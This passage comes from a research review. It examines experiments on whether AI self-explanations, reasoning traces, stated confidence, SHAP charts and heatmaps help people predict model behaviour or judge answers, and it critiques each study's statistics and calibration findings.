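| Quantifier made stronger or weaker ("all", "some") | 0.820 | 0.840 | +0.020 |
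| Overall | 0.614 | 0.634 | +0.020 |

### How much the explanations helped

Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour, although they call the gains "modest and uneven". Their accuracy figures support this only weakly. Across the seven rows, people made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 with explanations than without, and Hong and Roth report no interval or significance test for the difference. If all the predictions were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −3 to +7 percentage points. The comparison is more precise if the same people judged the same items twice, as the instructions suggest. Even then, a net gain of 15 would be significant at the 5% level only if fewer than about 60 of the 700 predictions had switched between right and wrong.

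Participants may also have predicted some answers correctly without understanding GPT-4. Hong and Roth report no balancing of the kind that Hase and Bansal used, so knowing the true answer could have helped. Repeating the model's first answer could also have helped. Across the full question set, the answer stayed the same for 60% to 65% of the questions with added facts, replaced terms or altered quantifiers. It stayed the same for 47% of the questions with a reversed assumption. If the 50 items resemble the full set, participants would have predicted those better by always repeating the first answer than they did with or without explanations.

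Confidence rose much more than accuracy. Whether this made calibration worse depends on what the ratings meant. If 1 means 50% (a pure guess between two answers), 5 means 100%, and the steps between them are equal, then mean confidence rose from 78% to 92%, and overconfidence from 16 to 29 percentage points. Other conversions give different figures, but for the second-phase ratings to match accuracy on average, a rating between "confident" and "very confident" would have to mean about 63%, which is an unusual way to use those words.

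Hong and Roth do not report confidence separately for right and wrong predictions, so their results cannot show whether the explanations improved discrimination. The published averages do limit how well confidence could have tracked correctness. In the second phase, 63.4% of predictions were correct and the mean confidence rating was 4.38 out of 5. Even if every correct prediction was rated 5, the wrong ones must have averaged 3.31 ([4.38 − 0.634 × 5] / 0.366), and they averaged more if any correct prediction was rated lower.

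So if every prediction counts equally in the reported mean, people's confidence in their wrong predictions averaged at least 3.31 with explanations, which is higher than their average confidence in all predictions without explanations. Their confidence in wrong predictions therefore rose, unless they had been surer of their wrong predictions than of their right ones in the first phase. The real increase was probably larger, because the 3.31 minimum assumes that people rated their confidence in every correct prediction as 5, which is unlikely. Confidence in correct predictions may have risen by even more, but the paper does not give the figures needed to check.

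The explanations may not have caused all of this, because every participant did the phase without explanations first. By the second phase, they had already practised making and justifying predictions, which could have raised both their confidence and their accuracy. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without explanations, so it can't show how much practice contributed.

The wording of the guidelines may also have raised the second set of ratings. The guidelines described the new text as the model's reasoning for the follow-up question, but in the bowling example it explains the answer to the original question. Anyone who took the guidelines literally had good reason to feel confident. Participants also rated their confidence before choosing "yes" or "no", so the rating may partly reflect how well prepared they felt for the question rather than how sure they were of their answer.

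### How people used the text

Participants' written reasons help explain why accuracy changed so little. An explanation helped when it contained a criterion that also applied to the changed question. When the change involved a condition the explanation had not addressed, people had no basis for predicting the answer. One participant noted that the explanation relied on the phrase "if all conditions align", and could not tell whether GPT-4 would still answer that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 under different conditions.

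A persuasive detail sometimes turned a right prediction into a wrong one. In the paper's example, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant had first used a simpler rule to predict GPT-4's answer correctly, but then inferred from the comparison that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. The comparison sounded relevant but did not determine GPT-4's answer. Hong and Roth chose these cases as illustrations and do not count them, so the paper does not show how often explanations did harm. A net gain of 15 predictions could include many changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

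Readers can also misjudge which parts of a model's reasoning matter. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people the step-by-step reasoning of two language models on simple arithmetic problems. For each of 50 target sentences, participants chose which of four earlier sentences would change the target if deleted. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

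In one text, about a man running 60-metre sprints, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the distance did not change the target, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same sentence on a question, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

Self-explanations may still help people predict a model's output. Levy and colleagues' task concerns the links between individual sentences, and a reader could get those wrong and still predict the final answer. Hong and Roth also found much larger gains when language models made the predictions, though the models agreed with the human participants on only about 60% of items. In a later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words,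 but a language model again made the predictions, and they did not measure confidence.

### Confidence recorded answer by answer

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) includes the kind of table that is missing for GPT-4's self-explanations. The researchers studied reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. They trained each agent to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as soon as possible.

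A hundred people each answered 16 questions. For each question, they saw a game situation with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, and rated their confidence in that choice. They identified the agent's goal rather than predicting its next output, but the task is similar to simulation because the right answer still depended on the agent, even when its behaviour made no sense to a human player.

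There were four types of explanation, with 400 answers each: a video of the agent in a similar situation, a text with a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps, a text describing the agent's next action, and a heatmap. For each confidence level, the table gives the share of answers that were right and the total number of answers. The AUC column is calculated from these figures, with ties counted as half.

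| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 80% of 5 | 31% of 32 | 49% of 92 | 56% of 213 | 60% of 58 | 0.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards | 56% of 16 | 31% of 72 | 33% of 132 | 37% of 149 | 35% of 31 | 0.51 |
| Text on next action | 56% of 9 | 29% of 42 | 29% of 129 | 30% of 172 | 21% of 48 | 0.47 |
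| Heatmap | 21% of 14 | 17% of 83 | 25% of 115 | 24% of 143 | 24% of 45 | 0.53 |

Confidence noticeably predicted correctness only with the video, and the effect was small. The video's AUC is about two standard errors above 0.5 if all the answers are independent, a generous assumption because each person gave four. The other three AUCs differ from 0.5 by no more than chance would explain. With the text on the agent's next action, people were slightly more confident on average when they were wrong (3.56 out of 5) than when they were right (3.43). Their "very confident" answers were right 21% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Although the ratings are not probabilities, this accuracy is hard to reconcile with any meaning of "very confident".

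People were also "confident" or "very confident" in more of their answers with the text on the next action (55%) than with the heatmap (47%). Overall accuracy was 29% with the text and 23% with the heatmap. This is weak evidence about the effect of prose because the explanations also differed in content. The video and the reward text were about the agent's future, while the heatmap and the other text concerned only its next move. The reward text also revealed one goal, since only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative expected rewards. People identified that goal half the time and did little better than chance on the other three. Towers and colleagues had no condition without an explanation, so their results cannot show whether any of the four explanations changed people's confidence.

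After each block of four questions, participants also rated how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. They gave the video 3.56 out of 5 and the text on the next action 3.50, although people had been right 53% of the time with the video and 29% with the text.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) also recorded confidence for each answer, in a pilot study of 33 people and four kinds of visual explanation. Participants saw a photograph of a bird with four explanations, each for a different species. They picked the one they thought belonged to the true species and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. With the researchers' own method, which divides the model's decision among parts of the bird, mean confidence was 2.95 for right answers and 2.32 for wrong ones. With PDiscoFormer, an existing method, people were more confident when wrong (2.54)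 than when right (2.40).

Each pair of means comes from only 99 answers, and the paper's significance tests cover accuracy, not these gaps. An answer counts as "right" here if it names the true species. Tomczyk and colleagues also measured the simulation score, which is how often people picked the species that the model had chosen. It was 51.5% for their method and 33.3% for PDiscoFormer, but the confidence figures do not show how sure people were when they matched the model.

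*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports a forward-simulation test with a related difficulty. Participants first classified beer reviews and news texts themselves, then saw an explanation, predicted the model's output and recorded their confidence. The researchers chose texts on which the models were right 80% to 90% of the time. Participants could therefore predict most outputs from the text alone, and their confidence might reflect how clear the text was. Their initial classifications were also judgments about the text rather than predictions of the model's output, so they are not a baseline for the later predictions.

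None of these experiments compares confidence in right and wrong predictions of a model's output with and without a prose explanation.

### Confidence and understanding rated outside the task

Some researchers ask for a general confidence rating before or after the predictions, which they cannot match to particular predictions. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), participants read a chatbot's instructions and predicted how strongly it would show six traits. Some participants also saw a display of the chatbot's internal activity. In a survey before the task, participants reported how well they thought they could predict the chatbot's behaviour.

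*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings only after the task. The study is useful mainly because it controlled how accurate the explanation was. Two hundred people saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on one short stretch of the curve, a peak in class A and a valley in class B. The rest was random and had similar peaks and valleys.

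A heatmap marked a stretch of each curve as important. It didn't show the class, so participants still had to work out the classification rule, and knowledge of the subject couldn't help them. The marked stretch overlapped the stretch that actually mattered by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

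| Overlap with the true region | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 |
| 85% | 0.625 |
| 70% | 0.544 |
| 55% | 0.525 |

The groups with 70% and 55% overlap were clearly less accurate than the group with perfect heatmaps. The difference between the 100% and 85% groups was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, many people stayed near chance, while others got 16 or more of the 20 curves right. Of the 23 who did that well, only 12 could name the peaks and valleys when Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, so a person can learn to predict a model without being able to describe its rule.

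People's sense of understanding fell less sharply than their accuracy. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although that group's accuracy was barely better than chance. Prose explanations based on an inaccurate attribution would contain the same kind of error, and readers might have just as much trouble noticing it.

Participants' ratings were related to their accuracy only in the group that saw fully correct heatmaps, where the correlations for the five rating questions ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most correlations were near zero. With 51 people, a correlation of 0.28 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly zero to 0.5. The correlations also compare participants with each other, so they suggest that those who felt they understood the AI tended to predict it better. They don't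 show whether a participant could tell her correct predictions from her mistakes.

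## Experiments in which people rate a language model's answers

People who ask a language model a question usually want to know whether its answer is true, not how it would answer a different question. Steyvers and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025) studied how confident people are that a model's answers are correct. Each of 301 participants read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Participants saw only the model's text, and the researchers compared their confidence with the model's own.

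### Finding the model's own confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 choose a letter. They then took the models' probabilities for A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 1. If the four probabilities were 0.08, 0.02, 0.60 and 0.10, which add up to 0.80, the model's confidence in C would be 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

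For short written answers, which have no fixed list of alternatives, the researchers used GPT-4o mini (labelled GPT-4o in their tables). The model first answered a trivia question. The researchers then gave it the question and its own answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "true", rescaled so that the probabilities of "true" and "false" added up to 1.

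The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. After recording a model's choice, the researchers sent the model a second prompt that stated its answer and asked for an explanation. This prompt did not mention the model's confidence, and participants never saw the confidence score.

### Default explanations

In the first experiment, 122 people read these default explanations. The table compares their confidence with the models' own, using expected calibration error (lower is better) and AUC (0.5 means confidence does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones).

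| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in calibration error the calibration gap, and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. The discrimination gap was large for all three models, and people were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The calibration gap was large for the multiple-choice questions, where people were mostly overconfident, but small for the trivia questions.

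The choice of questions may account for some of the overconfidence. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so they included more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger trivia sample correctly but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. A participant who knew the model's usual accuracy and said 85% every time would have been 22 points overconfident. This can't be the whole explanation, because PaLM 2 was about as accurate on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and people's calibration error was highest for PaLM 2.

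No group saw the answers without explanations, so the experiment does not show that the explanations made people overconfident. People may have been overconfident just because they expected the models to be good.

Most participants also lacked the knowledge to check the multiple-choice answers. After rating each answer, they gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two differed, the participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were not measurably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers (AUC 0.600, against 0.579 for the others). Because these were members of the public rating themselves, the result is weak evidence about real experts, who might notice errors that these participants missed.

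### Wording and length

The second experiment, with another 179 people, varied the certainty and length of the explanations. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. It gave a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or just a statement without reasons, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Each question appeared about equally often in each of the nine combinations of wording and length, whatever the model's real confidence.

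The wording strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest for "not sure" answers, higher for "somewhat sure" ones, and highest for "sure" ones. For each model, the data were over 100 times more probable if these differences were real than if there were none.

People were also more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after a bare statement of certainty. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Mean AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the data were about four times more probable if there was no real difference between the two than if there was one.

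The bare statements are the closest these experiments come to a condition without explanations. The versions with and without reasons stated the same certainty, so comparing them isolates the effect of adding reasons. The reasons raised people's confidence but did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

However, the researchers got the "not sure" explanations by instructing the model to explain why it was not sure, even if its answer was right and its internal confidence high, so these were not the reasons a model would normally give. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose their velocity. Its long "not sure" explanation raised the possibility that the carts were moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The short one ended by naming a different option as correct.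 Such invented doubts could have made the long explanations less informative than ordinary ones. But the default explanations, which had no invented doubts, still had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60.

Tone does not always affect people's judgments this much. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a model's moral judgment of a scene, with step-by-step reasoning in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. A confident tone cut the odds that people would report an error in the reasoning by about 40% compared with a neutral one, but it had no significant effect on how much they agreed with the judgment or trusted the system. People often have their own moral opinions, whereas few of Steyvers and colleagues' participants could answer the exam questions themselves. Steyvers and colleagues also used a different measure, people's estimates of the probability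 that a factual answer was right.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If people respond to the wording, a system could help them by choosing words that fit the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested this idea with a simple rule, in which p is the model's confidence and θ₁ and θ₂ are two thresholds:

- "not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "sure" if p > θ₂

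For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with a confidence of 0.46 would come with "not sure" and one with 0.90 with "sure".

The researchers reused responses from the second experiment instead of showing these matched explanations to new participants. They kept only the responses where the wording happened to fit the rule. For the answer with a confidence of 0.46, they kept the ratings from people who had seen "not sure" and dropped the rest. Since the three wordings were equally common, this left about a third of the data, or roughly 13 judgments per person.

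In the remaining responses, people's calibration error was lower than with the default explanations, falling from 0.264 to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, from 0.291 to 0.225 for PaLM 2 and from 0.165 to 0.111 for GPT-4o mini. AUC rose to 0.69, 0.65 and 0.69, respectively. For GPT-4o mini, people's calibration error was lower than the model's own (0.141), but their discrimination was still worse than the model's.

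The true improvement may be smaller, because the researchers chose the thresholds with the best combination of calibration error and AUC in the same data they used to measure the improvement. Averaged over all the threshold settings they tested for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.203 and AUC was 0.649, both better than with default explanations.

A further experiment with 81 people addressed the problem of invented doubts. The models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and in the published example the argument barely changed. With the same filtering, AUC was 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2, which suggests that the improvement came from the statements of certainty and did not require different reasons.

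All participants in the second experiment used a system whose wording was unrelated to its confidence. The researchers linked the two only afterwards, by filtering, although UC Irvine (2025), in announcing the research, described the wording as linked to the model's internal confidence. If the wording had been reliable, participants might have learned to give it more weight, which could have made the benefit larger.

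Better calibration did not make people's own answers more accurate among the multiple-choice responses that fitted the rule. People could recognize that an answer was doubtful, but they did not know enough to correct it. Better calibration would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up or ask an expert.

The rule also depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini are now old, but this separation is still imperfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds that the AUC of models' confidence is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers.

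Asking a model to state its confidence is not a reliable solution either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 questions. Larger models were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### Adding a group of answers without explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared answers with and without explanations, which Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment did not do. They gave 308 people eight yes/no or two-option questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Theta was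 right on half of the questions. Its answers came with an explanation, with links to sources, with both or with neither, and every participant saw all four combinations.

Participants then gave their own answers and rated their confidence in them from 1 to 7:

| Shown with Theta's answer | Confidence, Theta right | Confidence, Theta wrong | Accuracy, Theta right | Accuracy, Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
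| Nothing | 4.55 | 4.92 | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 5.26 | 5.47 | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 5.50 | 5.43 | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 5.83 | 5.61 | 79.9% | 23.1% |

When answers came without sources, explanations raised people's confidence by 0.71 points if Theta was right and by 0.55 points if it was wrong. Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between these increases. Because explanations led people to follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, people's overall accuracy rose only from 44.5% to 47.7%.

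These results are the most direct evidence that explanations themselves raise people's confidence in wrong answers. The ratings are not probabilities, so they cannot be used to calculate a calibration error. The questions were also unusual, because the researchers chose ones that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. As a result, the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one. That is probably why people were more confident in Theta's wrong answers than in its right ones, even without an explanation.

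The wrong explanations may also have been unusually persuasive, because the researchers had ChatGPT argue for both the right and the wrong answer to each question. However, they found these explanations similar to its ordinary responses.

Sources were more useful. On their own, they raised confidence by 0.95 points when Theta was right but only 0.51 when it was wrong, a significant difference. They also made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Most of the links led to accurate and relevant pages, which real systems do not always provide. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, but more careful people may have been more likely to click.

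*Trust Me on This* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for answers that a system had written from retrieved documents. Sources again raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored sources when a question was subjective.

Explanations can help when their flaws are easy to see. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so differences between the questions may have contributed to this gap.

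### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Many newer models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such traces help people recognize errors. They recruited 25 high-school graduates for each of five conditions and showed them DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

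| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this. People who saw the full trace told right answers from wrong ones as well as those who saw the two-sided explanation, and accepted wrong answers no more often than those who saw only the answer.

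The sample is also too small to rank the conditions. Each has about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so the 95% interval for any improvement over showing the answer alone extends about 20 percentage points either way. The largest improvement in the table is 14.8 points. Participants also rated their confidence, but the main comparisons use only their accept-or-reject judgments.

A trace that seemed helpful was not a sign of a correct answer. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full trace helpful and 36% when they did not, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (56% compared with 67%).

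More detailed reasoning is not always more persuasive. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people were told, correctly, that they had a relevant piece of information the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI's recommendation 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The difference between brief and extensive reasoning was not significant, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found a significant effect of length. Agreement is a coarser measure than a stated probability, so it could miss a small increase in confidence.

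*ReTrace* (2025) collected confidence ratings for answers with a plain reasoning trace and with two visual versions of it. Each condition had only 18 judgments, of which at most two were wrong, too few errors to measure discrimination.

### A trivia tournament with AI teammates

In most of these studies, people judged a single system for a few minutes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players working with 16 AI agents over 24 matches. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agents' accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%. Each team chose two agents as teammates for a match.

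Teams in the game made two kinds of decision about relying on AI. In the "tossup" rounds, an agent could answer for its team without showing the answer first, unless the team had muted it. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. An agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether its team would mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents active.

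In the "bonus" rounds, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw each agent's answer, confidence score and explanation, and gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A random choice between the two agents' answers would have been right 59.4% of the time.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with better decisions. Teams abandoned a wrong answer 12% more often when they had such explanations. In one case, one agent agreed with the team's answer at 95% confidence, while another disagreed at 80%. The players preferred the second agent's explanation because it referred to the text of the question, and they switched to that agent's correct answer.

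Gor and colleagues also measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each one predicted whether the agent was right and whether the team chose its answer. The best predictors of a right answer included a language model's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was. The teams' choices depended more on superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Citing evidence was the only feature that ranked among the six best predictors of both outcomes.

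This does not show that adding citations would improve people's decisions. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, and agents that cited evidence may have been more accurate or answered easier questions. Explanations also seem to have played a small part in most decisions. One of the researchers reviewed recordings of the matches and found that teams cited an agent's explanation as their reason in only 4.4% of decisions, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the agents and 35.0% for their own knowledge. Teams relied on the agents' confidence scores in 2.2% of decisions, and only about half of those decisions were correct.

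The players also got feedback on whether the AI had been right, which the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment did not. Over the tournament, the players' accuracy in choosing between agents that disagreed rose from 27% to 75%. The study did not test how much of this improvement came from reading explanations and how much from remembering which agents had been right before.

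## Experiments comparing prose with SHAP and heatmaps in assisted decisions

The trivia players' AI teammates were language models, so they could explain their answers in prose. Models that classify payments, students or photographs cannot write, and researchers who studied decisions made with the help of such models began with feature attributions. Few of these studies asked participants how confident they were.

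### SHAP without prose

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP values help people to decide if an alert is a false alarm. An alert is a positive prediction, such as a warning that a payment is fraudulent. In the first experiment, 102 students reviewed ten predictions that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged whether each prediction was correct using the person's details and the model's confidence score, and then judged it again with SHAP values added. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The experiment had enough answers to rule out a difference of more than five percentage points.

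A second experiment, with 57 people and a model of students' maths grades, also found no significant effect on accuracy, but it was too small to rule out a useful one.

The SHAP values changed how participants reasoned. When one student's absences had a large SHAP value, 11 of the 29 people who saw it mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not. In written reflections from the first experiment, student participants treated an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct. This could easily raise confidence in wrong predictions, but Weerts and colleagues asked about mental effort, not confidence.

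*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared SHAP with a simpler aid, the model's confidence. Participants guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000, saw the model's prediction and could switch to it. Some were also told how often the model was right about similar people, for example nine times out of ten. In the main experiment, with 72 people, this information made participants rely on the model more when its confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower. Their final answers were no more accurate, probably because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them.

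In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of SHAP values instead. Orange bars pushed the prediction above $50,000 and blue bars pushed it below. The chart reflected the model's confidence, which is low when the orange and blue bars nearly cancel out. But participants switched to the model's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, much like a group who saw only the prediction.

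The experiment had nine people per group, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect. It measured "trust calibration" through behaviour, by whether participants switched to the model's prediction more often when the model was more certain. Participants did not rate their own confidence.

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, ran a larger version of this task with 112 people and did ask about confidence. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $100,000, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, then received help and gave a final answer. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw the model's confidence, a third also saw how often the model was right for each class, and a fourth saw all of this plus SHAP charts.

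SHAP improved people's understanding of the model but may have harmed some of their decisions. When both the participant and the model were confident, final answers were slightly less accurate than first answers, and this decline was significant only in the SHAP group. Papantonis and Belle suggest slight overreliance as the cause. The evidence is weak because this is one of 16 combinations of group, human confidence and model confidence. Unlike the other groups, the SHAP group also had to pass a short test on reading the charts.

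Participants rated their confidence only before they received help, so the experiment cannot show whether SHAP changed it. After their final answer, they rated how much they had relied on, understood and trusted the model.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared confidence with and without explanations. Forty-eight people made parole decisions alone, with an AI's help, and with an AI's help plus an explanation about fairness. Their mean confidence scores were 16.60, 16.36 and 16.46, respectively. The differences were not significant, and the largest was about a tenth of the standard deviation. These explanations may affect people differently from a SHAP chart, so the study is only indirect evidence about SHAP.

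### Heatmaps without prose

Researchers who study images have asked about confidence more often. In *HIVE* (2021), participants saw predictions with one of four kinds of visual explanation and rated their confidence in each one. They tended to believe both correct and incorrect predictions, although they were more confident overall in the correct ones. Nobody judged predictions without an explanation, so the result does not show that the explanations caused this tendency.

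*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) compared two kinds of heatmap with a structured attention graph, a diagram that shows how different combinations of image regions affect the model's confidence. People who saw the diagram were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while people who saw heatmaps were about equally confident in both. The diagram group also got more answers right (8.6 on average, against 5.3 and 5.4 with the heatmaps). Confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better when a task is easier, so the diagram may have helped people answer the questions without making them better at judging their own answers.

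Heatmaps can look equally sensible for right and wrong predictions. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) describes an experiment with dog photographs, including one of an Eskimo dog that a model labelled as a malamute. Two of the heatmap methods often highlighted the dog's whole face, which seemed reasonable and made the wrong label persuasive. A third method highlighted the entire body. People found that too vague and rejected the predictions, so this method's worse heatmaps improved their accuracy on images the model had got wrong.

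### The same reasons in a sentence or a table

Prose often differs from a feature attribution in content as well as form. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, came close to separating the two. They gave 286 people multiple-choice commonsense questions, such as what a man who arrives at work stressed would drink in the break room to calm down. A virtual robot suggested answers and was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions.

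The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive one of seven kinds of explanation or none. One group saw a relevance score for each feature of the scenario, and another saw a sentence that named the most relevant feature. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, so the scores only imitated the output of a method such as SHAP.

The sentence and the table had almost the same effect. Mean trust was 63.5 with the sentence, 61.8 with the table and 63.1 with no explanation. When the robot was wrong, average agreement with its suggestion was −13.5 with the sentence and −13.7 with the table, where a negative score means disagreement. With a flow chart of true-or-false checks, the score was +10.8, significantly higher than with the sentence or the table. Silva and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy or in how often people accepted the suggestions.

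Another comparison shows that people can feel they understand more when an explanation is written as a sentence. One group saw a table of the probabilities of the four answers, and another saw only the highest figure, in a sentence such as "85% of experts agreed on this answer." Participants rated their understanding of the robot's reasoning at 65 with the sentence and 35 with the table. But the sentence also attributed the figure to agreement among experts, which is a reason to believe an answer, while the table gave no source for the robot's certainty.

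Participants rated their agreement with the robot rather than their confidence in their own answers, and the two can differ. Silva and colleagues found that people sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion they said they disagreed with, so acceptance is a poor substitute for stated confidence.

David Martens and colleagues also recorded decisions in their credit-scoring test of stories based on SHAP values. Marusich and colleagues note that the stories did not change how often people's decisions agreed with the model's. Neither experiment reports the calibration of people who saw SHAP-style scores and people who saw prose. Lukassen and colleagues compare confidence with correctness for SHAP with and without prose, but their judges were language models.

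### Visual puzzles in three stages

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction it came with. Twenty-seven master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. They answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 each time. They earned money for correct answers, and the researchers told them the AI was right about 76% of the time.

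In one block of puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, supplied the answer and three or four lines of reasoning. In the other, a specialised network called DCNet supplied the answer, with a heatmap as the explanation. To make the heatmap, a program covered one small square of the image at a time and measured how much DCNet's score for its chosen answer changed. The heatmap highlighted the squares that changed the score most when covered.

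| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. Adding the explanation significantly raised their confidence (p = 0.010) but hardly changed their accuracy (p = 0.960).

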